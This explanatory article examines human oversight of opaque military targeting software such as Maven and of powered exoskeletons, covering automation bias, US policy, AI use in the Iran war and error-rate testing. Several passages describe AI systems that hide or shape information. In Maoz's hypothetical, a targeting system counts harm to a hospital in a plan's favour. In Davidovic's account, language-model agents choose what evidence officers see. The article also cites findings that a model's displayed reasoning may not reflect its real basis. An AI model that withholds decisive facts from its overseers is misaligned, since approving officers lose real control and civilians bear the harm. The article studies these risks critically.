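# Human oversight of military systems and powered exoskeletons whose reasoning the operator cannot inspect

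## The systems and what their operators can see

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame or boot that adds force to its wearer's movements. Armed forces want the software because their drones and satellites collect far more data than analysts can look at. They have been interested in exoskeletons since the 1960s, largely because soldiers carry heavy loads on foot.

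Separate research communities study military systems and powered exoskeletons, but in both cases an operator is in charge of an opaque system, meaning one whose route from inputs to output the operator cannot follow. The operator may be a commander, an imagery analyst, a member of a weapon crew or a soldier wearing exoskeleton boots. Overseeing the system means at least noticing that its output is wrong in time to do something about it.

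### A target recommendation in the Maven Smart System

The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which US forces have used in the 2026 war against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of the programme, counted 20,000 active users (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon's AI chief has since said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender do broadly similar work, though the systems differ considerably in detail.

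Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, provides much of the public detail on what happens next. The video enters the Maven platform alongside many other feeds, which can include satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled images to recognise certain kinds of object, searches the video and puts a yellow box around each one it finds. An analyst then reviews the label and accepts or rejects it.

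A few mouse clicks move an accepted detection into a targeting workflow. The Pentagon's AI chief demonstrated the step as "left click, right click, left click" in a video quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. The software then compares the weapons within reach of the launcher, and an algorithm proposes and ranks them. The user can weigh the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS describes this as a ranking of weapons for a single target. Choosing among targets is a separate step. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that soldiers in the Army exercises that shaped the system practised narrowing possible targets to the lawful and valid ones, then prioritising them.

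The request to strike then goes up the chain of command for approval. Once a person approves it, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A Palantir representative told Rozouvan about a case with a more direct link to the weapon, in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

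People still act at several points in the decision loop, but at fewer than before. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the programme, says its developers counted six points where humans were present. With Maven, computers replace people at three of them, and people only supervise at another. Her figures date from 2023 and 2024, and the software has changed since.

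The screen shows an approving officer where the object is, how the model has labelled it, the imagery, the positions of friendly forces and civilians, and the weapons available. CSIS mentions no display of which image features led to the label, or of how often the model errs on that kind of object in similar light. An object that the model missed has no box, and the officer can easily overlook it because the boxes, which are meant to direct scarce attention, draw it away from the rest of the picture. The older arrangement was hardly better at catching such objects, since nobody reviewed the footage from some drones that filmed around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan.

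Small display choices also affect what an operator can check. When Project Maven first sent its algorithms to a base in Somalia, the software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Manson told Hendrix that the developers also had to choose between an open box and a solid blob for the marks, and that a blob could cover whatever a person was carrying on the shoulder, including a weapon.

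Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, now add another layer. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts develop courses of action. An officer who reads a language model's summary of these detections is two steps removed from the original images, because another model has already labelled them.

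### One step in a powered ankle exoskeleton

The Dephy ExoBoot is a powered boot that assists the ankle, for instance when the wearer is carrying a heavy rucksack. The U.S. Army's *Army study looks at how exoskeleton tech adapts to Soldiers* (2021) describes a laboratory study of the boot and states that neither the wearer nor anyone else directly controls it. An onboard computer determines when and how to help, using mechanical sensors, models of human behaviour and machine learning.

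Powered exoskeletons need control in layers, according to Stirling, Siu and colleagues, in *Human Factors Considerations for Enabling Functional Use of Exosystems in Operational Environments*. The upper layer settles what the wearer is doing. The ExoBoot of 2021 assisted only walking, so its controller had to tell walking from running, skipping or dancing. The next layer estimates the gait phase, which is how far through a stride the leg is. One simple method uses a clock. If the heel last struck the ground at time t₀, and recent strides have lasted T seconds on average, then the phase at time t is

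φ = (t − t₀) / T

which runs from 0 at one heel strike to 1 at the next. The controller looks up the torque, or turning force, for that phase on a stored curve. The curve typically peaks at about the middle of the stride, shortly before the foot leaves the ground. The lowest layer takes this commanded torque and adjusts the current in the motor until the motor delivers it.

An error in the estimated stride time mistimes the push on the leg. Suppose the curve peaks at φ = 0.5 and T is 1.1 seconds, so the strongest push comes 0.55 seconds after the heel strikes. If the wearer hurries and this stride lasts only 0.9 seconds, the push peaks 61 per cent of the way through it, when the toes are already leaving the ground and the push is too late to be of much use. Other controllers estimate the torque at the wearer's ankle from sensor readings, often with a learned model, and command a fraction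 of it, so their estimate can be wrong in size as well as in timing.

The wearer issues no command during any of this and feels the device push without seeing its reasons. Stirling and colleagues point out that most feedback from an exoskeleton is tactile, so a person can learn the device only by wearing it, whereas the operator of most other robots can stand back and watch.

Changes of mode are harder to follow than single pushes. The wearer selects some of them, but others happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, without any action by the wearer. The automation may even do something other than what the wearer selected. Stirling and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton that supports the knee during walking but goes passive beyond a certain knee angle to make sitting down easy. A wearer who starts a squat with the motor's help, and so uses the thigh muscles less, may pass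 that angle, lose the support and fall.

The military status of powered exoskeletons is much less clear than Maven's, and it is hard to establish which armed forces, if any, issue them to troops in 2026 and which only test them. *Exoskeleton robotics* (Zheng, Ramli and Zhang, 2026) describes a field moving from laboratory prototypes towards clinical, industrial and daily-life use, and does not include military service among those uses. It traces modern research to Hardiman, a US military-led project of the 1960s whose 680-kilogram machine never became practical. A later load-carrying design, the Human Universal Load Carrier, tried to swing the leg forward before the wearer was ready and increased the energy the wearer used in walking, which it was meant to reduce.

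In the ExoBoot study, 20 participants, a few of them soldiers, walked on a treadmill for about an hour. Most of the evidence on how people and powered exoskeletons work together comes from laboratory devices like this one and may not apply to a tired soldier on a hillside who is watching for an enemy.

### What hides the reasons

Complexity is the most familiar source of opacity. A learned model turns pixels or sensor readings into an output using a very large number of numerical weights set in training, and reading those weights does not give a person a reason for the output that they can check. Zheng and colleagues note that controllers based on an explicit model of the body and the device are usually easier to interpret and validate, but they cope poorly with fatigue, changing tasks and differences between users. Engineers accept the opacity of learned controllers because they adapt better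 to the individual, although it is less certain how they will behave with a new person or a new task.

Some of what operators cannot see is known to other people but kept secret. Probasco withholds the details of Maven because it is an operational system. Maven also restricts data and adjusts its interface according to a user's role or clearance, so two officers looking at the same target may see different evidence. For commercial reasons, a supplier may not tell its customer how a model works or what data went into it.

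Lack of time can make even a simple, fully documented system opaque in use. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the targeting process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. The remedy depends on the cause of the opacity. A higher clearance addresses secrecy, and a slower tempo addresses haste where the enemy allows it, but even with both, an analyst cannot read a learned model's reasons from its weights.

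A machine assessment is any judgment that a machine gives its operator. It can be an identification, a diagnosis or a prediction, and the kind of assessment affects how it can be checked. The label on the launcher is an identification, and a second sensor may confirm or contradict it on the spot. A report that a radar or a vehicle is healthy is a diagnosis. It often comes from a built-in test, a routine by which equipment checks itself, and a mechanic can check it by opening the equipment up, if a mechanic is available and the equipment can be spared. A forecast that a battery will run out of shells, or a simulation of how a strike would turn out, is a prediction. Nobody can check it against the facts when the decision is due, and if the commander acts to prevent the forecast outcome, nobody may ever know whether it was right. In every stride, the ankle exoskeleton both identifies the activity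 as walking and predicts when the stride will end.

### The time available

A walking stride lasts about a second, and the push from an ankle exoskeleton takes a fraction of that, so nobody can approve the push before it comes. The wearer can respond only afterwards, by bracing, slowing down or switching the device off. Any protection during the step has to be built into the device.

Air defence crews have only seconds to act. A missile that travels a kilometre per second, and that radar first detects thirty kilometres away, arrives in half a minute, and the crew has to identify it, decide and fire within that time. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have had an automatic mode for this since the 1980s. Once operators activate it, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, the systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves. Operators therefore decide in advance, when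 they turn the mode on, and that decision covers every engagement that follows.

Planned air strikes are far slower. The American cycle for tasking aircraft takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions, because planners must match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. That gives staff time to check a target twice, although they have spent much of it keeping spreadsheets and slides consistent. A separate process handles targets that appear at short notice, using a small number of aircraft kept on alert.

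Software such as Maven is speeding up the slow end of this range. The agency head quoted by Breaking Defense said that in one exercise a targeting cell cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes, and that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell has roughly 20 people doing work that occupied more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. If those 20 shared the 1,000 decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This is a rough calculation based on a goal, but meeting that goal would bring ground targeting close to the tempo of air defence.

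### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output. A crew may distrust a radar but follow it because they have no other source of information, while an analyst may trust a detector completely but still check its labels because the rules require it. An experiment that measures only trust or only reliance can therefore mislead about the other.

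An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right under current conditions. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Maven exercises noticed an algorithm doing worse when the weather changed. If a hypothetical detector is right 95 times in 100 in clear air and 70 times in 100 in fog, an analyst who always expects 95 is well calibrated in clear air but trusts the detector too much in fog.

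Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe its two usual forms in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong output, such as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry because the model labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no alert came, such as when an analyst overlooks a launcher in plain view because the model drew no box around it.

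Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject machine advice that is correct or better than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

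These terms were developed for systems that give advice, which a person can accept or reject. An exoskeleton gives no advice, and its wearer relies on it by letting the muscles do less. New users sometimes resist the device instead, which makes their muscles work harder than before. Both adjustments may happen without any conscious judgment about whether the machine is right. Zheng and colleagues say trust between wearer and exoskeleton is understudied. They also say that too much assistance weakens muscles and dulls attention, while too little raises effort and the risk of a fall.

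## The view that approval is not control when the reasons are hidden

In the Maven workflow, a person approves a strike before the software sends the order to fire. Some critics accept this but think it gives the person little control. An officer who does not know why the software recommended a target can approve or reject it but has little basis for judging the recommendation. These critics include a neuroscientist, a philosopher and several human rights organisations. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an American major, also argues for "meaningful human control" of AI by the Department of Defense. The dispute is about military systems. Wearers of powered exoskeletons approve nothing after switching the device on, so nobody offers their approval as a safeguard.

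### The munitions factory

The usual assurance about military AI is that a human stays "in the loop", meaning that the machine cannot complete an attack without someone's consent. The neuroscientist Maoz disputes this in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion* (MIT Technology Review, April 2026). He argues that overseers cannot know what a system intends, because nobody properly understands how these models work. "Intends" here can refer to the result the system is working towards and the means it has settled on, without implying that it has a mind.

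In his example, a commander tells a system to put a munitions factory out of action. The system compares ways of doing this and recommends hitting the building where the plant stores its explosives, and the screen shows a high probability of success. An officer confirms that the factory is a lawful target, sees the figure and approves without knowing what went into it. The explosion would also wreck a nearby hospital, and the factory would burn to the ground because the fire crews would go to the hospital first. The system counts this in the plan's favour. Nothing on the screen is false, but the officer has approved the attack without knowing that it relies on damage to a hospital.

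This can happen because an order such as "destroy the factory" leaves out most of what the commander cares about. A human subordinate would know without being told not to burn a hospital as a diversion. A system that searches for the most effective plan accounts for such unstated limits only if its designers or its training made it do so.

The officer in this example could have caught the problem without understanding the model. If other staff, using other tools, had estimated the damage to nearby buildings, they would have found the hospital. So the example is a better argument against approving a strike based on one number than against human approval in general. Maoz's argument still applies to side effects that nobody thought to check for. The officer also can't rely on the software's own explanation, because Chen, Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What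 They Think* (2025) that a language model's displayed reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

Hidden reasons matter less when a second sensor can check the software's label than when the software makes a prediction, such as the factory plan's probability of success. If the software labels a man as a member of an armed group based on whom he telephones, and the pattern it found is the only evidence, that label is nearly as hard to check as a prediction.

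### Agents that choose the evidence

Maoz's officer at least receives a plan to judge. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines an earlier stage, in which software selects the evidence the officer sees. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic focuses on agents built on large language models. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as databases and sensors. It then checks the results and tries again if it has not reached the goal.

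Davidovic's main case is data fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors into one picture. Older software can alert an operator when something crosses a perimeter, but only because a programmer anticipated that condition. An agent could handle a request that nobody planned for. Davidovic imagines a commander who thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent which one. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probability.

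Davidovic argues that the abilities that make agents useful also take decisions away from people. When the evidence is weak, an agent can send another sensor. It can also accept lower confidence because its memory includes the last time, when the shade of trees made this kind of vehicle look a different colour. The agent also decides when to consult a human, and even if engineers write a rule for this, a language model will interpret it.

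The commander's goal can also shift as the agent carries it out. An agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector would divide that order into smaller goals, such as surveillance and coordinating interceptors, and reorder them whenever a new radar track appeared. The agent's memory makes mistakes harder to spot. Two situations may look the same to an observer, but the agent may treat them differently because of something it recorded hours earlier. The observer cannot easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

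She then argues that human control requires, at a minimum, that a person's judgment be part of the explanation for the outcome. If an aircraft hits one building rather than another mainly because of what an agent collected, weighed and left out, the approving officer's judgment explains very little. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who receives a police file. The file says that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but it omits a video that gives the suspect an alibi. Although the prosecutor makes the final decision to bring charges, anyone who asks why an innocent person ended up in court will look first at what the police left out.

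Davidovic considers two other stages at which people might exercise judgment. People design and test the agent before anyone uses it, but its plans change so much with context that she doubts the intentions of its designers and testers could explain a particular strike. People could also monitor the agent while it works, but she thinks no human could follow so many steps in real time. Another AI system would therefore have to do the monitoring, and it would do its own interpreting.

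Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, so it is uncertain how far her argument applies to present systems. Her main illustration is Lattice, a battle-management platform made by Anduril, but she says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. She also thinks that human control can reduce the safety risks of simpler object-recognition systems. Her argument therefore has little bearing on Maven's yellow boxes, and much more on any language model that gathers and selects material on top of them.

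Her standard is also open to dispute. Commanders have always acted on evidence that someone else selected, and few people would say that a general who relies on an intelligence staff has no control. But when agents select the evidence, the general no longer has people to question and, if necessary, discipline. An approver may also make a difference by refusing. An officer who rejects the three bad recommendations in a hundred has prevented three wrongful strikes, even if the other 97 would have gone ahead anyway. However, the officer can identify the bad ones only if the evidence on the screen gives some sign of them, and in the prosecutor's case the alibi was not in the file.

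### What American policy covers

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its core requirement is that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every attack. A summary by the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense now also uses, adds that a weapon must have performed reliably and effectively under realistic conditions, and that its use must comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

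Critics say that the directive does not apply to decision-support systems. Its stated purpose covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", and Maven is not a weapon. The directive clearly covers a missile that selects its own target. If a separate program selects the same target and shows it to an officer, who then orders an ordinary missile to hit it, the directive arguably does not apply to the program, even though software may have contributed just as much to the choice of target.

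Other law still applies to the officer, but apart from holding commanders responsible for lethal decisions, it sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI can be used, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a report for CNN. International talks also focus on weapons. A United Nations group of experts has spent years negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 version, which Davidovic quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group was still meeting on 1 September 2026, when a representative of Human Rights Watch addressed it (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

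The Pentagon wants more of the software that worries Davidovic. Its January 2026 AI strategy lists seven priority projects for the fiscal year (Department of War, 2026). One, Agent Network, is to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic adds that a few days later the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. These plans do not show that agents already run any part of American targeting.

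The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* on 16 September 2026. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

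Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that nearly all of them require some human control, but none fully defines it. Senator Mark Kelly's bill comes closest, because it requires training and design features that help operators understand the system and the context of its use. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for additional review. That would help with errors the software can recognise as doubtful, but not with wrong answers it gives confidently. Just Security also questions whether operators have meaningful control when they approve a system's final output without examining the data and intermediate steps behind it.

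### How US forces used AI in the Iran war

Official statements confirm that American forces used AI in the war, but they give few details. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds (quoted in Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). He did not name any product.

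The Pentagon's AI chief gave a more specific account in June, in a sworn declaration submitted in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, he stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven that were used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". A sworn declaration deserves more weight than a promotional video, but "contributed to workflows" could mean anything from proposing targets to handling paperwork.

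The accounts of Claude, Anthropic's language model, come from the press. Lyngaas cites multiple unnamed sources familiar with US operations, who say that tools such as Claude sifted through data and flagged potential targets for commanders. NBC News reported that Palantir's software relied partly on Claude. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* states as fact that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. The claims about Claude and the declaration about Grok are compatible, because Maven could have used both.

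Public accounts do not make clear whether a language model proposed targets or only summarised reports on targets that people had already chosen. The difference matters a great deal, because a model that proposes targets determines which places people consider. A summary can still mislead, but an analyst can go back to the reports. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether humans reviewed the output of AI in the war, and at what point.

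Records may not settle the question afterwards either. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in strikes on Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Hehir advocates tighter rules, and her account is second-hand. If it is right, the Pentagon also could not have established how a person had checked any AI output.

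### The Pentagon's reply

Hegseth gave the Pentagon's answer to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said. "AI is not making lethal decisions." Some outside analysts broadly agree. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran and that it is a mistake to think AI has removed people from the loop.

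Hegseth's statement is a good answer to anyone who claims that software ordered the strikes, and no public evidence shows that it did. It also keeps responsibility with a person, which matters if a strike turns out to be unlawful. But Maoz and Davidovic accept that a human approves. Their complaint is about what that human knows, which the statement does not address. To answer them, the Pentagon would have to show what its officers see before they approve, how often they reject a recommendation, and whether the recommendations they reject are the bad ones. A very low rejection rate would not prove that officers approve without thinking, because the recommendations might be good. It would be worrying if officers also approved targets that testers had deliberately made wrong.

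There are doubts inside the military too. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that the American model of human decision-making in AI-enabled war makes unrealistic assumptions about how people behave. It predicts that people under pressure to keep up will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the software or change its settings without permission. At best, this would preserve "an illusion of human control". Unlike Maoz's argument, this one would apply even if the software's reasons were clear, since an officer approving decisions in bundles has no time to read the reasons. The argument is a forecast about future wars, and experiments on automation bias provide a better test of it.

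### Human reasons are partly hidden too

Another reply is that a commander cannot inspect a human analyst's reasoning either. People often give sincere explanations for their choices that miss the real causes, and tiredness, fear or a wish to please a superior can shape an analyst's judgment without appearing in the written assessment.

*Measure What the Machine Does Not What It Means*, a response to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, makes this case with the strike that human analysts, lawyers and commanders had approved and that hit a school in Minab. It concludes that militaries should hold the whole process, including the people in it, to a clear performance standard and worry less about what the machine intends.

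The comparison is fair and exposes a weakness in Maoz's position. If control requires full knowledge of the reasons behind a recommendation, no commander has ever had control. The critics need to show that a machine's hidden reasons are worse than a person's.

There are some grounds for this view. A commander can ask an analyst which images they looked at, what they ruled out and what would change their mind, and the analyst's career may suffer if the answers are false. Different analysts also tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion catches some of them. Copies of one model share the same faults, so asking another copy is much less useful. Armies have long experience of how exhausted or frightened people go wrong, but far less experience with learned models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes these models as "trained, not programmed" in *Hands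 on the Trigger* (2026). It says their behaviour is not reliably predictable in conditions unlike those of their training, though it accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

None of these differences is absolute. Analysts who share a headquarters and a set of outdated records can all make the same mistake, and a model that engineers have tested thoroughly might be more predictable than a staff officer who has not slept. The reply therefore shows that hidden reasons do not by themselves disqualify a machine, but not that any particular machine is good enough. That depends on how well the machine performs in conditions like those of the war in which commanders will use it.

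### What the critics want instead

The critics disagree about the remedy. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put rules and guarantees in place. This would deal with hidden reasons by removing the recommendations, but it would also remove correct ones, including any that would have steered a commander away from civilians. The moratorium's scope would depend on the meaning of "basis", which might or might not cover a detector that only shows an analyst where to look.

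In War on the Rocks, Davidovic urges allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now which judgments must remain human. She considers a ban on language-model agents in data fusion and battle management unrealistic, because armed forces are already building and buying them. Instead, she wants governments to stop treating human approval as the central safeguard where it cannot work. She fears that it becomes "window dressing" and draws attention away from other protections, such as better testing and software limits that no language model can reinterpret.

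Davidovic also expects people to supervise these agents through other AI systems, and thinks this will change the job. Someone who supervises a monitoring agent judges whether that agent is working properly, which is a different question from whether a building is a lawful target. She says these supervisors will need very different training, and armed forces will need a new way of deciding who is responsible when a strike goes wrong.

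## The view that tested performance and training can justify reliance

A second view of oversight is that operators do not need to inspect a military system's reasoning if they know how often it errs in the conditions they face and have trained on its limits. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown how often the drugs help and what harm they do.

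This view is a direct answer to Maoz and Davidovic. An officer may not know why the software put a box around an object, but knowing that the boxes are usually right over open desert and often wrong among trees gives the officer a basis for accepting some and rejecting others. Much then depends on the testers and on whether they report the right figures.

### What military testers measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how American testers should evaluate AI under realistic operating conditions. It defines an AI-enabled system as anything, from hardware to a data system, that operates wholly or partly using AI. It should therefore cover targeting software that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system, whereas Directive 3000.09 arguably does not.

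The manual's basic measures are accuracy, recall and precision. Accuracy is the share of the system's classifications that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but usually very low precision, so testers need both measures.

They also need data that the developers have never seen. The manual provides for an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, and testers withhold it so that developers cannot tune the system to the test. The set should include out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* adds that tests should push a system at least to the limits of its expected missions, and sometimes beyond its normal operating limits.

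The manual also requires tests of the people who use the system. Testers evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. This comes close to measuring oversight. The manual also lists interpretability among the things to evaluate, so it still treats the system's inner workings as relevant.

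Some of the results go into a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended use, its performance in various conditions and its limitations. An officer at a screen needs a shorter summary. For an imaginary launcher detector, the summary might state that testers tried the detector on daytime drone video over desert and farmland but never over snow. It would give the rates of both types of error, such as 5 in 100 launchers missed and 5 in 100 harmless vehicles wrongly flagged. It would also list known failures, such as mistaking fuel tankers for launchers or missing launchers under netting. It would include the software version because an update can change these figures.

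### Why the same detector can be right 28 or 95 per cent of the time

Suppose this detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 19 of the hostile objects (95 per cent) and 49 of the 980 harmless ones (5 per cent). The officer therefore receives 68 alerts, of which only 19, or 28 per cent, are correct. An officer who remembers the 95 per cent figure from training might believe nearly all 68 alerts.

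The detector is not faulty. It flags almost all the hostile objects and only a small share of the harmless ones, but harmless objects are so common here that most alerts are false. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined, and it greatly affects how likely an alert is to be right. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, the same detector would give 500 alerts, and 95 per cent of them would be right.

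| | 20 of 1,000 objects hostile | 500 of 1,000 objects hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 28% | 95% |
| Hostile objects missed | 1 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so the officer cannot use it to detect the difference. In the first case, a program that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate.

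The general formula uses the recall r, the false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless objects that the system flags) and the base rate b. The probability p that a flagged object is hostile is

p = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Testers can measure recall (r) and the false-alarm rate (f), but before a battle they have to estimate b, the share of objects that are hostile, from intelligence about the area, and the estimate may be little more than a guess. Precision depends on b, so it is risky to report it alone on a model card. If half the objects in the test set were hostile, the card would report a precision of 95 per cent, but an officer watching a road full of civilian traffic might get 28 per cent. It is safer to give operators the recall and the false-alarm rate, along with the mix of objects in the test.

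If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the object, the probability that the object is hostile rises from 28 to 88 per cent. This holds only if the two sensors err independently, and programs trained on the same images often do not.

### When acting on an alert costs less than ignoring it

Knowing the probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may differ greatly in cost. Let C_false be the cost of striking a harmless object and C_miss the cost of leaving a hostile one alone. A strike on a flagged object then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The strike has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

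p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90 per cent. An alert that is right 28 per cent of the time falls far short, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time clears it. The alert confirmed by a second sensor falls just short, at 88 per cent. A single alert from this detector would be enough only if about a third or more of the objects in the area were hostile.

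The officer can also act on the alert by sending a drone for another look, in which case a false alarm only wastes a flight. If a miss would be nine times as bad as a wasted flight, the threshold for acting drops to 0.1, and the 28 per cent alert is well above it. The same alert can therefore justify a closer look but not a strike, which is probably the most useful thing an operator can learn from the calculation.

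The formula is a decision aid and does not replace attackers' legal duties. They must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An alert that passes the threshold does not satisfy either duty, and a second look may be legally necessary even when the formula favours firing at once. The nine-to-one ratio is also a moral judgment about whose lives to put at risk, which testing cannot provide.

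Exoskeleton designers have to work out in advance how often a controller will wrongly release its support. Stirling and colleagues describe a knee exoskeleton that goes passive when the wearer sits down. Suppose the wearer of such a device takes 5,000 strides and sits down 20 times in a day. If the controller mistakes 1 per cent of strides for sitting, it releases the knee wrongly 50 times, more than twice as often as the wearer sits. A wrong release can cause a fall, whereas a missed one makes sitting awkward, so the designer should require a high probability that the wearer is sitting down before the controller releases the knee.

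### Training in the limits

Performance figures on a card are of little use to an operator who does not know what kind of mistake to expect. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that everyone involved needs a basic understanding of how learned models work. A model gives the output its training data make most likely and does not separately check whether that output is true. Its errors can therefore look absurd to a person, and it may assign them high confidence. An operator who understands this will often check a few of the signs a human analyst would look for and compare them with the system's result.

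One proposal is for "co-learning labs", where a team trains with its own AI system in staged operations. In one example, a sergeant practises recovering an isolated soldier and learns when the system's identifications are reliable and which signs in the surroundings suggest it has missed something. Engineers then use recordings of the exercise to adjust the system to her.

The first half of the proposal is sensible and resembles how soldiers learn to use any equipment. The second half makes it harder to rely on test results, because once engineers have adjusted the model, its old error rates describe an earlier version, and each team ends up with a slightly different system to test. Stadelmann and his co-authors acknowledge that the proposal is partly speculative.

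### When the tested rates stop holding

The main objection to this view is that trials measure performance on data already collected, and a war can produce different data. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve drawn through a set of points. The curve follows the true pattern well where the points lie close together, but it can be badly wrong in a wide gap between them, and the values it gives there look like any others. They conclude that accuracy in testing is not a sufficient reason to trust a system in deployment.

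In one of their hypothetical cases, a system ranks possible targets using patterns from earlier conflicts. It ranks a site highly because it resembles past hostile sites. But civilians have started storing their own supplies at such sites since the training data were collected, so the recommendation is wrong even though the system matched the pattern correctly. In another case, an anomaly-detection program flags sudden changes but misses a slow shift in how people move that would worry an experienced analyst.

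According to Oliverio, a speaker named Chapa said at the September 2026 congressional hearing on military AI that slight changes in input can produce substantially different outputs, and called for specialised training. A detector that passes a test on one image may therefore fail on another, even if a person can barely tell the two apart.

Errors also accumulate when a result depends on many steps. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that classifies 95 per cent of image patches correctly. If an item needs 30 patches, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Similarly, when a language model summarises thousands of detections, some of them will be wrong, although not every error will affect its conclusion.

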